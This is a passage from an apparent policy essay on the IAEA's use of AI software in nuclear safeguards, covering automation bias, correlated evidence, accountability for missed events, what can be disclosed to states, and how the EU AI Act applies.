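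Managers can check whether people reject flags often enough. In the earlier example, only about five of 105 flags were correct. If analysts accepted 20 of them, around 15 of those decisions would be wrong. A low rejection rate would be a warning sign, even if a person had signed every record.

Finally, the analyst's reasons should be enough to support the finding without the software's score, as a picture of a cask with no matching declaration would be. A colleague who has not seen the score can read those reasons and judge whether they are sufficient. This check is less demanding than the full double review described earlier, but it cannot reveal evidence that the software did not show either of them.

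### When several clues have one source

Written reasons can look independent when they come from the same source. Andreas Persbo, who then ran the verification group Vertic, told Bloomberg that a false assumption entered without a proper qualifier would produce a false result, and that analysts could "end up convincing" themselves "that shadows are real".

Suppose the odds that a site is undeclared are 1 to 100. An analyst then finds three clues, each five times as likely if the site is undeclared as if it is not. If the clues are independent, the new odds are:

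(1 ÷ 100) × 5 × 5 × 5 = 1.25

This corresponds to a probability of about 56%. But if all three clues repeat a single document, the analyst should count it only once, which lowers the odds to 0.05, or a probability of about 5%. If the document is a forgery, it may add nothing. Software that maps links between people, places and material could display the three clues as separate lines leading to the same site, so it needs to show where each clue came from.

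False information was a practical concern in 2018, when Israel announced that it had taken 55,000 files from Tehran. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group told Bloomberg that even a little false information could cause many unnecessary snap inspections. A sound record would show which findings depend on those files and which rest on samples or other independent evidence.

### Who is responsible for what

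Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, distinguishes the IAEA staff's technical assessment from the Board's decision on non-compliance, which can be political. Alvira notes that neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the safeguards agreements use the term "non-compliance", and that states have never agreed on a definition. A finding of non-compliance does not prove that a state has a secret weapons programme.

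Responsibility for an accusation is fairly clear. The analyst answers for the reasons behind a finding, the Director General for the report, and the Board for its decision. It is much less clear who answers for missing an event that the software never flagged, because the analyst did not see it, the developer did not choose the alert threshold, and the Board may not know that a threshold exists.

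An agency can name one manager to approve each alert threshold and accept responsibility for the events the software does not flag. That manager should sign a statement of how many events the software discarded, how many of those analysts checked, and what the analysts found. The State evaluation group would then know how much of an apparently clean result depends on the software.

The IAEA's records have to last because staff may have to explain a judgement two decades later. The agency's 2025 findings on Iran, for example, concern a programme that ended in the early 2000s. Murphy and Barr, in *Establishing Ethical Guidelines for Applying Artificial Intelligence to IAEA Safeguards*, note the agency's high staff turnover, so the person who made the judgement will probably have left by then. The agency should keep the original data, the software version and its settings, the flags shown, the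 events opened, and the analyst's reasons. If staff can still run the old software, they can also check what it would have flagged under a different threshold.

### What a state could fairly ask to see

Murphy and Barr held a workshop in September 2022 on an imaginary AI system set in 2031. The system would combine satellite video, public records, social media, scientific literature and the IAEA's own documents, then make recommendations on the likelihood that a state had diverted material. The IAEA's later rule against recommending conclusions seems to prohibit such recommendations.

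The 15 participants thought states would worry about false accusations, unjustified bias, the handling of their data and not knowing who was accountable. They considered the social media and public records components especially risky, because profiles can be false and people can share a name. They favoured audits, record-keeping and ways for people to question the data and results. But all the participants came from the US Department of Energy's side, so the workshop shows what American specialists expected states to want.

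In its reply to the May 2025 report, Iran complained that the agency had raised new claims, including one about a uranium metal disc, without sharing the supporting material. It objected to photographs supplied by an adversary and to the use of one poor-quality satellite image to trace containers from Varamin to Turquzabad. It also said it had received no information about a reported match between particles found at two places.

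Iran had an obvious interest in discrediting the report, and the agency did not accept its explanations. Still, some of Iran's requests would be fair from any state. A state cannot properly answer a claim about a container without knowing which container, when and where. The picture is usually more useful for answering such a claim than the algorithm that selected it.

| A state could ask | What the agency could disclose | What it may need to withhold |
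|---|---|---|
| What is the evidence? | The picture, measurement or record, with its time and place | The identity of a confidential source |
| Did software select or label it? | The software's role in the case | Details that reveal how to avoid a flag |
| Does the software work? | That it passed qualification, and when | Recall for each camera and type of movement |
| Does the agency treat states equally? | An independent reviewer's finding | Other states' data and settings |
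| Who made the judgement? | The responsible office and its reasons | The names of individual analysts |

Full disclosure would help a state that wanted to cheat. Suppose material could leave a plant past any one of three cameras, and the software's recall is 95% on the first, 80% on the second and 50% on the third. If the state picked a route at random, the software would flag the movement 75% of the time. If the agency published the three figures, the state could choose the third camera and cut the chance of a flag to 50%.

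The agency must also protect confidential information about other states, which may include the footage it used to train a detector. Suppliers may want to protect trade secrets, but this is a weaker reason for secrecy. An agency can avoid this problem by buying software only if the supplier agrees to let agency staff and an independent reviewer inspect and test it.

Byline Times raises a concern about suppliers that does not depend on its claim about the uranium surge. Palantir works for the American and Israeli governments, which both attacked Iran. The IAEA says that MOSAIC protects confidential information in an "autonomous IT environment". To reassure states, the IAEA could let a reviewer confirm that no supplier can read the data, change the ranking or install an update without the agency's approval.

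An independent reviewer would not satisfy everyone. Bloomberg reported in 2018 that a Russian official had recently said the agency's growing powers were justified only if safeguards remained objective and clear to member states. It also reported that the Non-Aligned group had said the agency's credibility was at stake. States would have to agree on who chose the reviewer. Even so, a reviewer who reports to the whole Board could test claims of bias without publishing details that would help states evade safeguards.

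### Laws and official principles

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the best-known legal rule that mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. Developers must design "high-risk" AI systems so that overseers can understand the system's limits, stay aware of this bias, ignore or reverse the output, and stop the system. For systems that identify people at a distance, two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

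Article 14 of the AI Act does not bind the IAEA, an intergovernmental organisation with legal immunities, even though its headquarters are in the EU. The Act does cover EU institutions, including the European Commission, whose inspectors carry out Euratom safeguards. But Article 14 applies only to high-risk uses, such as certain systems for policing, recruitment or the safe running of electricity supplies. Finding casks in safeguards footage does not appear to be a high-risk use, though recognising plant workers' faces might be.

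| Text | Relevant requirement | IAEA safeguards | Euratom safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Human oversight of high-risk systems, including awareness of automation bias | Does not apply | Probably does not apply |
| EU data protection law | Limits on fully automated decisions about individuals | Does not apply | Applies only to decisions about people |
| UN principles for the ethical use of AI (2022) | Human oversight and accountability | Apply as policy, not as law | Do not apply |
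| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | Training to reduce automation bias | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The safeguards agreements bind the IAEA, but the model for comprehensive agreements dates from the early 1970s and has no rule on automation bias. It requires the agency to tell a state the results of inspections and the conclusions it has drawn. A state can ask the Board to consider a question about how the agency applies the agreement. It can also take some disputes to arbitration, but not a Board finding that the agency is unable to verify that no diversion has occurred. The Euratom Treaty of 1957 gives inspectors wide access to places, data and people, but it also long predates the use of AI to review footage.

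Even if Article 14 applied, it would not be enough. Making analysts aware of automation bias is among the weaker remedies, since general warnings had little effect in the Sandia experiments. The power to override the software is more useful, but analysts can override only a result that seems wrong to them, and they seldom notice a missing flag. The IAEA and the Commission could go further in their own policies by requiring random audits of discarded events, tests with planted anomalies that cover the analyst as well as the software, and a named person responsible for the audits and tests.
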